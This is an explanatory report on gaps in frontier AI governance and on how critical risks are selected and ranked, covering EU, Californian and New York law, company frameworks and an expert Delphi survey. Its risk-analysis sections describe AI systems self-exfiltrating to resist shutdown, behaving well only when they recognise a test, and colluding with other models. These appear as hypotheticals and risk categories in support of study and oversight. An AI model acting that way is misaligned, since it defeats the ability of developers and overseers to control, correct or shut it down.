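# Governance gaps in frontier AI: how critical risks are identified and assessed

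## What frontier AI governance is and what counts as a gap

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, standards, public commitments and company policies that governments and developers use to try to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. These harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models acting outside their operators' control. The field is young. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI Safety Summit hosted by the United Kingdom. Companies made joint commitments in Seoul in May 2024, the EU's AI Act entered into force that August, and three American states have since passed their own laws.

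These instruments were developed separately and quickly, and they are incomplete. A governance gap exists where existing instruments and institutions provide less than managing a risk requires. The shortfall may lie in the wording of a law, an understaffed agency, or a test that cannot detect the danger it is meant to detect.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gave an early version of this definition, covering models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The frontier moves as models improve, so a frontier model of 2023 is not one now. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, also define the frontier by capability and set no threshold for computing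 power. They include models that lead in a specialised domain, as well as robots and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) built on frontier models.

A company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it, which is hard if the law covers only the "most advanced" models. Legislators have therefore mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A model trained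 with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU presumption but not the Californian law.

Compute is a rough proxy that can err in both directions. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would carry the systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 training operations within a few years, most of them far from the frontier. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, worried that a count of training operations may miss the capability developers were gaining by letting models compute for longer while answering. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's later account supports this concern. They attribute much of the recent improvement on complex problems to computation at the time of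 use and training after the main run.

A governance instrument is any law, standard, official guideline, international declaration or company policy meant to steer how people build or use AI. The term covers both statutes backed by fines and promises made in a blog post, so it helps to ask which kind is meant.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose one kind of incident has a one-in-ten chance each year of injuring 100 people, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring 10,000. Both have an expected toll of ten injuries a year, but frontier AI rules concentrate on the rare, large incident. In this report, a critical risk is one severe enough that a law, code or company policy requires systematic assessment. Each instrument has its own legal definition of that severity.

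A model's lifecycle runs through planning, training, internal use, release, operation and withdrawal. A model can do damage before it is released. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that a dangerous model might leak, be stolen, or cause harm while only its developer was using it.

Three more words separate things that ordinary talk about "dangerous AI" runs together. Capability is what a model can do, propensity is what it tends to do, and an affordance is something that its setting and tools allow it to do. An experiment that Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, recount has an example of each. The AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine:

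- Capability: Claude could identify demand for speciality drinks and find products to meet it.
- Propensity: it offered steep discounts when employees prompted it, and repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost.
- Affordance: it controlled prices and stock. It had no body, though it proposed at one point to deliver products in person, in a blue blazer and red tie.

A later version, with improved models and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. When different people dealt with the same system at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, although its capabilities had not changed.

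The same distinction applies when the stakes are higher. A model may be able to write working attack code but almost never do so unprompted, and it may run in a sealed test environment or on a live network. A rule based only on capability gives a company no reason to reassess an old model after connecting it to powerful new tools. In its 2023 paper, the UK government suggested a new assessment in that case.

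### The main instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Who it covers | Does it bind? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Companies that sign: 16 at first, more by February 2025 | No | 21 May 2024 |
| Company safety frameworks | The company that writes the framework | Only where a law says so, as in California | Seoul signatories promised theirs by the February 2025 summit in France |
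| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 training operations (a presumption), or of models the Commission designates | Yes | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act | 10 July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
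| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes | Start of 2027 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now version 3.0 | AI developers and service providers in general | No | First version September 2024 |

Much of the rest of frontier AI governance grew out of the Seoul commitments. The UK government announced them with sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page lists later additions. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The terms, reproduced in AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024),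 are fairly demanding. Companies are to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and in the extreme not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for companies that ignore them.

California has since given safety frameworks legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The developer must not make materially false statements about its compliance, and it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework. It still chooses its own thresholds, so the law makes its commitments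 binding but specifies little about what they should be, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on its revenue as much as on the compute it uses. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It must report serious incidents and publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, covering details such as intended uses, restrictions and supported languages. It does not have to have a framework or publish summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments.

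The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate those risks, and the voluntary Code of Practice describes one accepted way of doing so. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, while those that don't must prove compliance by other means. Eight of the sixteen original Seoul companies are on the Commission's list of full signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The other seven, including Meta and Zhipu.ai, are not listed, but any of them that offers a covered model in the EU must still comply with the Act.

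*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a class that depends mainly on intended use in fields such as education or justice, to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

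The two newer state laws resemble California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York will require developers above the revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The Illinois law adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). China's framework began as guidance without legal force. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also list Chinese rules for particular uses of AI, including generative services, the labelling of generated content, human-like interaction and agents.

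### Five kinds of gap

The most obvious kind of gap is a risk that an instrument does not mention. For example, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with a closed list that does not include large-scale manipulation of the public. By contrast, the EU requires providers of the most advanced models to address harms including "harmful manipulation", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

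A law can mention a risk without requiring anyone to address it. The opening findings of SB 53 state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. The operative part creates no duties covering these models and only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their less advanced ones. Someone who checked the statute by keyword search would wrongly count this risk as covered.

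Duties can also exist without enforcement. Providers of the most advanced models had to comply with the AI Act from 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish violations. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the "technical compliance dialogues" held with companies in the meantime. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model, order its withdrawal and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

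Legal power does not close this gap if the regulator cannot use it. In July 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the whole implementation team. A later report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, judged projected staffing and budgets inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

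A clear, enforceable rule may still fail because no valid measurement exists. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Seven months earlier, in 2023, the UK government had recommended thresholds precise enough for independent observers to agree on, but conceded that testers probably could not define a set of observations that would reliably detect every identified risk. It advised setting deliberately low "buffer" thresholds and drawing on expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well as fixed tests. Evaluation has advanced since then, but the problem has also changed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the qualities the AI Act uses as proxies for performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit agents poorly.

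The last kind of gap is a stage of the model lifecycle that the rules don't cover. Large developers in California must assess the risks of using their own models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The start-up with $300 million of revenue has no such duty, even if its unreleased model is just as capable. The EU has a less severe gap of this kind, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Code still calls for risk assessment during development, but it applies only to companies that signed it.

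### Why a gap needs a yardstick

To identify a gap, an assessor has to compare what exists with some statement of what ought to exist, so people who use different statements find different gaps in the same law.

SB 53 has no gaps in subject matter when measured against its own definition of catastrophic risk, but it does when measured against the Commission's list for the most advanced models. That list names five examples: loss of control over a model, cyber offence, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. SB 53 fully covers loss of control and incidents with these materials. It covers cyber offence only in part, because it includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight but not attacks by a human hacker with a model's help. It doesn't cover manipulation or fundamental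 rights. The list can't show whether these two omissions are defects, because that depends on whether one thinks a frontier statute should deal with those subjects or leave them to other law.

Gardhouse and colleagues also started from a list, but theirs covers challenges that agents raise: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. They find that the AI Act gives misuse relatively little attention, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. They also find that the Act falls short on distributing the benefits of agents fairly, an equity problem that a list of catastrophes would not have included.

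Expert opinion tends to reveal other kinds of gaps. When the chairs of the Code's safety chapter listed what was still missing, they named whistleblower protection, recruitment procedures and a unit to monitor the technical frontier. Comparing legal texts with a list of risks would probably not have revealed these gaps. The chairs' judgement is valuable because they had spent nine months working with the AI Office, but they were also assessing a regime they had helped to build. Such findings also go out of date quickly. By August 2026, the AI Office had opened a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI providers.

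A third yardstick comes from other hazardous industries. The UK government's 2023 paper mentions one common test used there, that an organisation may accept a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by capability alone. A framework that names a dangerous capability and a matching safeguard can therefore satisfy the Seoul text but fail the industrial test, because the company never asked whether it could reasonably have reduced the risk further. Some people doubt that a technology with so short a record can fairly be compared with older industries, so anyone who uses this yardstick has to defend the comparison.

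The gaps an assessor finds also depend on the evidence available and the scope of the assessment. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh scored 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information. They found most countries relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements in areas that included reporting incidents and near misses. Public information can't always show whether such arrangements work. California, for example, exempts the summaries that developers send it on internal use from its public records law, so an outside assessor can confirm that the reporting channel exists but not whether the summaries are useful. The study also deliberately leaves out military uses of AI, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal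 government. An assessor who adopted either scope would find no gap in the governance of military AI, even if there were a large one.

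## Deciding which risks must be assessed

No developer can test a model for every harm that people fear from AI, so somebody has to cut the long list of possible harms down to a short one. Only the harms on the short list get tests, safeguards and reporting duties, however careful the later work is.

### The long list

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks and classifications. To compile it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers in April 2024 for documents that mentioned AI, a risk or harm, and a framework, taxonomy or review. The search, together with following up references and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Software that learned from the reviewers' early decisions helped pick out relevant records, and the reviewers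 stopped after screening 7,945, when the rest were unlikely to qualify. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 experts had recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 met the criteria.

The team quoted each risk from its source where possible, then classified the risks in two ways. The first classification covers how a risk arises: whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The second covers the kind of harm, with seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page defines each subdomain, from unfair discrimination to failures among interacting AI agents.

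The figure of 1,725 includes repeats of the same danger. If ten frameworks each list privacy leaks, the database gains ten entries. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries. The total has more than doubled since then because the team added 31 frameworks, so the increase does not measure a rise in danger from AI.

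The repository is more useful as a check on other lists. The average framework in it covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20, so an assessor who uses one published framework as a checklist will probably miss about two-thirds of them. Risks from interactions between AI systems appear in 7 percent of frameworks, and the welfare of AI systems appears in 3 percent.

The AI Risk Repository can't show which risks matter most, because it doesn't record their likelihood or severity. Those judgements have to come from elsewhere, such as structured polls of experts. The repository's search also excluded documents that weren't in English and those about a single sector or category of risk. Slattery and colleagues had not formally tested whether outsiders using their categories would sort a new risk the same way.

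### How the EU's Code selects risks

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to conduct an open-ended search for risks, in which they decide what qualifies, and to assess a fixed list of four risks.

For the open search, the provider compiles a list of risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code offers examples to draw on, among them major accidents, damage to democratic processes, threats to economic security, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The provider must also consider serious incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and anything relevant that the AI Office has told it. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. The Code calls three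 characteristics essential, all of them taken from the Act's definition:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Abusive chatbot messages would probably fail here, since much weaker models can write them.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.
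- The impact can propagate at scale across the value chain, the chain of businesses that build on a model and supply one another. A fault in a model that sits inside thousands of products could do this.

Six other characteristics count towards a finding of systemic risk but aren't essential. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or with its reach, materialise faster than safeguards can respond, set off other risks, be hard or impossible to reverse, or let a few people cause disproportionate harm. The Code doesn't weight these characteristics, set how many are enough, or quantify "significant impact". In doubtful cases, signatories are to interpret the list in good faith, considering probability and severity. A provider that finds no risks beyond the four fixed ones has still followed the procedure, and a regulator who disagreed would have to show that the search was poor.

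The four specified risks don't depend on that judgement:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk covers attacks and accidents that a model enables, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
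- Harmful manipulation means enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, with large populations or high-stakes decision-makers as targets.

A provider may conclude that its model poses an acceptable level of any of these four risks, but only after writing and analysing scenarios for how the harm might occur. Damage to fundamental rights is one of the Commission's five examples but isn't one of the four. The Code includes it in its description of manipulation. Otherwise, providers must assess it only if their open search identifies it as a risk that qualifies.

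### Severity in the state laws

California and New York define severe risk by counting casualties and dollars. Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done at least one of three things:

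- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The single-incident rule excludes some very large harms. If a model running unsupervised committed ten unrelated frauds costing $200 million each, the damage would total $2 billion but wouldn't meet the definition, because no single incident passes $1 billion. A single fraud costing $1.1 billion would meet it. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A model that repeats a textbook passage on toxic chemicals therefore poses no catastrophic risk under the law, even if somebody misuses the passage.

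New York's RAISE Act originally covered "critical harm", with cut-offs of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same cut-offs, kinds of conduct and exclusions as SB 53, and does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. An assessor who relies on a summary from December 2025 will therefore be using a repealed definition.

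### How companies choose

Developers made their own lists of risks before any law required one, and OpenAI's list has changed most visibly. Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026) traces the changes. The company's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, model autonomy and persuasion, each on a scale from low to critical. In April 2025 a revised framework dropped persuasion on the grounds that it did not fit a document aimed at specified severe harms. OpenAI now defined those harms as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

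The company's threshold is far higher than California's legal one. If an accident killed 500 people, the death toll would be ten times the state's casualty threshold but still short of the company's "thousands". The company's damage threshold is at least 200 times the state's.

OpenAI moved persuasion to its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. That work was real, but Maynard points out that it had no published thresholds, no responses promised in advance and no dated public record of how the company's thinking changed. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that included harmful manipulation, in response to SB 53 and the EU rules. OpenAI describes its approach to this category as exploratory and less developed than its other work.

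Maynard compared safety and compliance documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and found a similar pattern. Acute risks that lend themselves to numbers appear throughout. Manipulation appears where the law compels disclosure but is missing from most of the frameworks that companies designed for themselves. Maynard infers four filters that a risk tends to have to pass:

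- measurability, or whether anyone can test for it
- severity, or whether the harm is large enough
- auditability, or whether someone can check the company's work on it
- competitive cost, or what managing the risk would cost the company against its rivals

OpenAI states its severity floor, but Maynard inferred the full set of filters from the risks that remained. Documents can show which risks were dropped more reliably than why. Maynard also based the paper on a draft by Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, one of the four companies, then spent three days rewriting it alone. The dates of OpenAI's changes can be checked without that draft because the documents are public.

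### Three risks put through the criteria

Three invented cases show how much the criteria differ.

- Cyberattack: a criminal group uses a frontier model to find weaknesses and write attack code, then directs an attack that shuts down a power grid. Sixty people die and property damage reaches $3 billion.
- Loss of control: a model copies itself to outside servers, its developer can't shut it down, and it causes $2 billion of property damage in one incident.
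- Job loss: over three years, employers use frontier models to replace five million workers who each earned $50,000 a year.

| Criteria | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Code's four specified risks | Passes | Passes | Not on the list |
| Code's open search | Already covered | Already covered | Depends on whether only the most advanced models could cause it |
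| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Fails, because people directed the attack | Passes | Fails |
| OpenAI's 2025 severity floor | Passes if a worse attack is plausible | Passes if a worse escape is plausible | Passes only if lost pay counts as economic damage |

The repository groups cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm, loss of control with AI systems that pursue their own goals, and job loss with inequality and declining job quality. It includes all three risks because it has no test of severity.

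The result is oddest under the state laws. The sixty deaths exceed the cut-off but would not count, because the criminals supervised the model and it neither helped with a CBRN weapon nor escaped anyone's control. The same deaths would have counted if the group had launched an autonomous agent and left it to choose and attack its own targets. A developer that tests only for risks that meet the statutory definition could therefore miss the most familiar form of the threat, in which criminals supervise the model.

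Job loss falls outside the state laws because it involves none of the listed conduct, it doesn't arise from a single incident, and lost wages are hard to describe as damage to property.

Job loss is more likely to qualify for assessment under the Code's open search. Thousands of businesses can build on one model, so the effect propagates at scale, and five million lost jobs should count as a significant impact if enough of them are in the EU. It is harder to establish that the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, because it isn't if employers could have made the same cuts with older or cheaper ones. The answer depends on a forecast of what employers will do with each generation of models, so two honest providers could reach opposite conclusions.

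A severity floor applies to the harm a type of risk could cause, so the 60 deaths don't settle whether cyberattacks would meet OpenAI's floor. An attack on several grids at once might well cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The five million workers lose $250 billion in pay a year, which is above the floor if lost pay counts, but job loss was not one of OpenAI's four original categories. Maynard's other filters may explain this omission better than severity does. No test of a model before release shows how many employers will dismiss staff, and customers pay partly to save labour.

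### Should the list be short?

The argument for a short list of mandatory risk assessments starts from the fact that some harms cannot be reversed. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread, or a model once copies are running on unknown machines, so the assessment has to come before release. By contrast, a company can correct a biased hiring tool and a court can award compensation, although neither fully repairs the harm.

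A developer can also act on these risks, for example by testing whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, training it to refuse, and testing again. The results concern one company's model, so a regulator knows whom to hold responsible. Unemployment, by contrast, depends on many models, thousands of employers and the state of the economy, and if one developer held back, its customers might just move to a rival.

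Long lists of risks also take a long time to assess. The European Commission's text of the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. At that rate, a single team assessing risks one after another would need 80 business days for four risks and 480, or nearly two years, for all 24 of the repository's subdomains. Companies can run evaluations in parallel, but qualified evaluators are scarce, and a provider that must assess every risk may assess each one less thoroughly. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to keep the scope narrow by saying clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

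In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) mainly criticize the AI Act for tying systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced individual models. In finance, they point out, systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system, often through links between institutions that each look sound. Ordinary models can also cause large-scale manipulation, discrimination and false output, and they see no good reason to call these harms systemic only when a frontier model causes them. They propose judging a risk by the scale and scope of the damage, whether it creates collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, whether it may be irreversible, and whether complex connections let it cascade.

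Hacker and colleagues give examples of risks that a search centred on one model could miss. Banks that use models trained on similar data may all sell at once in a crisis, even though each model passes its own tests. On the social network X, the chatbot Grok produced non-consensual intimate images at scale, which Hacker and colleagues treat as a combined failure of the model and the platform. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that rules built around separate models and systems will probably miss risks that arise once agents are working in real settings.

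Concentration of power is harder for defenders of the short list to exclude, because it meets their own first criterion. A company or government that used AI to gain lasting control over an economy or a state might be very difficult to dislodge. The Code includes concentration of power among its examples for the open search but not among the four specified risks, and the state laws leave it out, even though more than 75 percent of the documents in the MIT repository discuss the domain it belongs to, socioeconomic and environmental harm.

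Maynard uses "orphan risks" for risks that nobody takes responsibility for, and "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the best evidence for the idea. Maynard sees little sign that manipulation suddenly became more likely between April 2025 and May 2026, but Californian and European rules began to influence the company's published list in that time. If those rules explain OpenAI's treatment of persuasion, a risk's absence from a voluntary framework is weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

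Measurability is also a weaker defence than it appears. The EU's Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, reports that safety benchmarks for the Code's own four risk categories are still in development. A strict measurability criterion might therefore remove some of those categories, while one loose enough to keep all four can't justify excluding fundamental rights. Risks that no company has to assess also attract less of the work that would make them measurable.

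Supporters of a short list can answer that OpenAI's return to assessing manipulation shows their approach working. Regulators saw an omission and added one item, without requiring assessments of everything else. Supporters can also note that OpenAI describes this work as exploratory, because a legal duty to assess a risk doesn't create a method for assessing it. The Code describes itself as one part of a body of EU law, and other statutes may be better suited to discrimination, privacy and jobs.

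Risks can be left to other laws only if those laws cover them adequately. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large platforms to address risks to fundamental rights and elections, and Hacker and colleagues think it identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. But these requirements apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a model that businesses use through their own software could fall outside them. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act does not adequately protect privacy when agents carry personal data between a user's private and professional life. Even when methods for assessing a risk are underdeveloped, an exploratory entry in a published framework lets outsiders criticise it and compare it with next year's version.

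A short list for developers is reasonable if it covers harms they can test for and prevent, but other risks may still need to be assessed by someone else. A labour ministry is better placed than an AI company to measure job losses, and a financial regulator can check whether banks depend on the same model. This division works poorly for concentration of power, because the developer or the government may be the one that gains it. For that risk, those who favour a broader list have the better case, and an assessor should look for a check that is independent of both the developer and the government.

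### Finding risks that no list contains

These selection methods work on risks that somebody has already thought of. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) offers its catalogue of risks as a checklist but warns that it is not exhaustive. It notes that safety engineers assume people will overlook things, so they combine checklists with experienced specialists who can connect a new situation to past incidents.

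Gipiškis and colleagues also distinguish a risk from a risk source, which is something that can create a risk. Assessors who start from sources can find harms that a list of disasters leaves out. The Code lists 37 possible sources across capabilities, propensities, and affordances and context, including the ability to recognise an evaluation, a tendency to collude with other models, and access to physical systems. Assessors can also consider what might happen when several sources combine. For example, if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test and also controls laboratory equipment, they might foresee an accident that they would miss by considering either feature alone.

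The MIT repository's two classifications can make this more systematic. Each of the 24 subdomains can involve a human or AI cause, an intentional or unintentional outcome, and a time before or after deployment, which gives 192 combinations. Those with few or no entries are worth examining. For example, a failure among many AI agents doing research inside a company has little coverage, since only 13 percent of the risks in the repository arise before deployment and few frameworks cover interactions between AI systems. Many empty combinations will be implausible, but ruling those out takes little time.

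Open-ended red teaming is a search for surprises in the model itself. Red teamers are testers who try to make a system fail. Instead of the target they have in an ordinary exercise, such as getting a model to explain how to make a weapon, they have a realistic setting, a range of tools and permission to follow up anything strange. They record unexpected behaviour, change the conditions to see whether it recurs, and ask what harm it could cause if the model had more access or less supervision.

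Anthropic's vending-machine experiment was a routine evaluation, not a red-team exercise, but it shows why an open-ended setting helps. Claude offered to make deliveries in person and, when told that it was a computer program, tried to contact Anthropic's security team. A test that recorded only profit would have missed this behavior, and few testers would have thought to put it on a checklist. However, testers see only what happens in the settings they build, so an exercise that finds no problems is weak evidence that a model is safe.

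Incident records cover settings that no tester would build. One classification in the repository's December 2025 update is based on 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI, and another on 135 real-world chatbot incidents. These records contain only harms that have happened and been reported, so they are least useful for rare disasters. Under the Code, signatories therefore also consider near misses and recognise that they should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research. This work takes time, so the chairs of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office to have a unit for it.

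There must also be a way to add newly discovered risks to the official list. In the EU, a risk can be added through the open search as soon as a provider judges it systemic. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only the risks it lists, and the yearly review that SB 53 requires from January 2027 covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Starting in 2028, New York's regulator must include any recommended updates to the RAISE Act in a yearly report, but only the legislature can change the definition.

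## Ranking the risks by expert judgement

Once a developer or regulator has a list of risks, it must decide which to deal with first. This is difficult because the worst harms from frontier AI have no track record from which to calculate a probability, so the usual alternative is to ask experts.

### The Delphi study

A Delphi study is a survey repeated in rounds. Experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior panellist to sway the rest, and the written reasons help separate real disagreement from different readings of a question. The panel can still be just as divided after the final round.

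In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository as their list of risks. A total of 214 experts completed all three rounds. In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of earlier answers and each other's comments, with AI-generated summaries.

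For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no AI-specific measures. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

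| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
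| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The answers yield two measures, the mean severity of a risk and its probability of catastrophe. Answers that match on the first can differ on the second. Suppose one expert gives 50 points each to "substantial" and "severe". Another gives 10 points each to the two lowest levels, 30 to "substantial", 20 to "severe" and 30 to "catastrophic". Both answers have a mean severity of 3.5, but the first expert sees no chance of catastrophe and the second sees a 30 percent chance.

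### What the experts concluded

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean probability of catastrophe of at least 10 percent. These were the five with the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Catastrophe under business as usual (95% confidence interval) | Catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
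| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from misuse, a model with the wrong goals, or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

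The order within this group means little, because the severity scores differ by at most 0.05 and their intervals overlap. Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the experts' answers, so the intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They do not reflect the possibility that the whole panel is wrong in the same direction.

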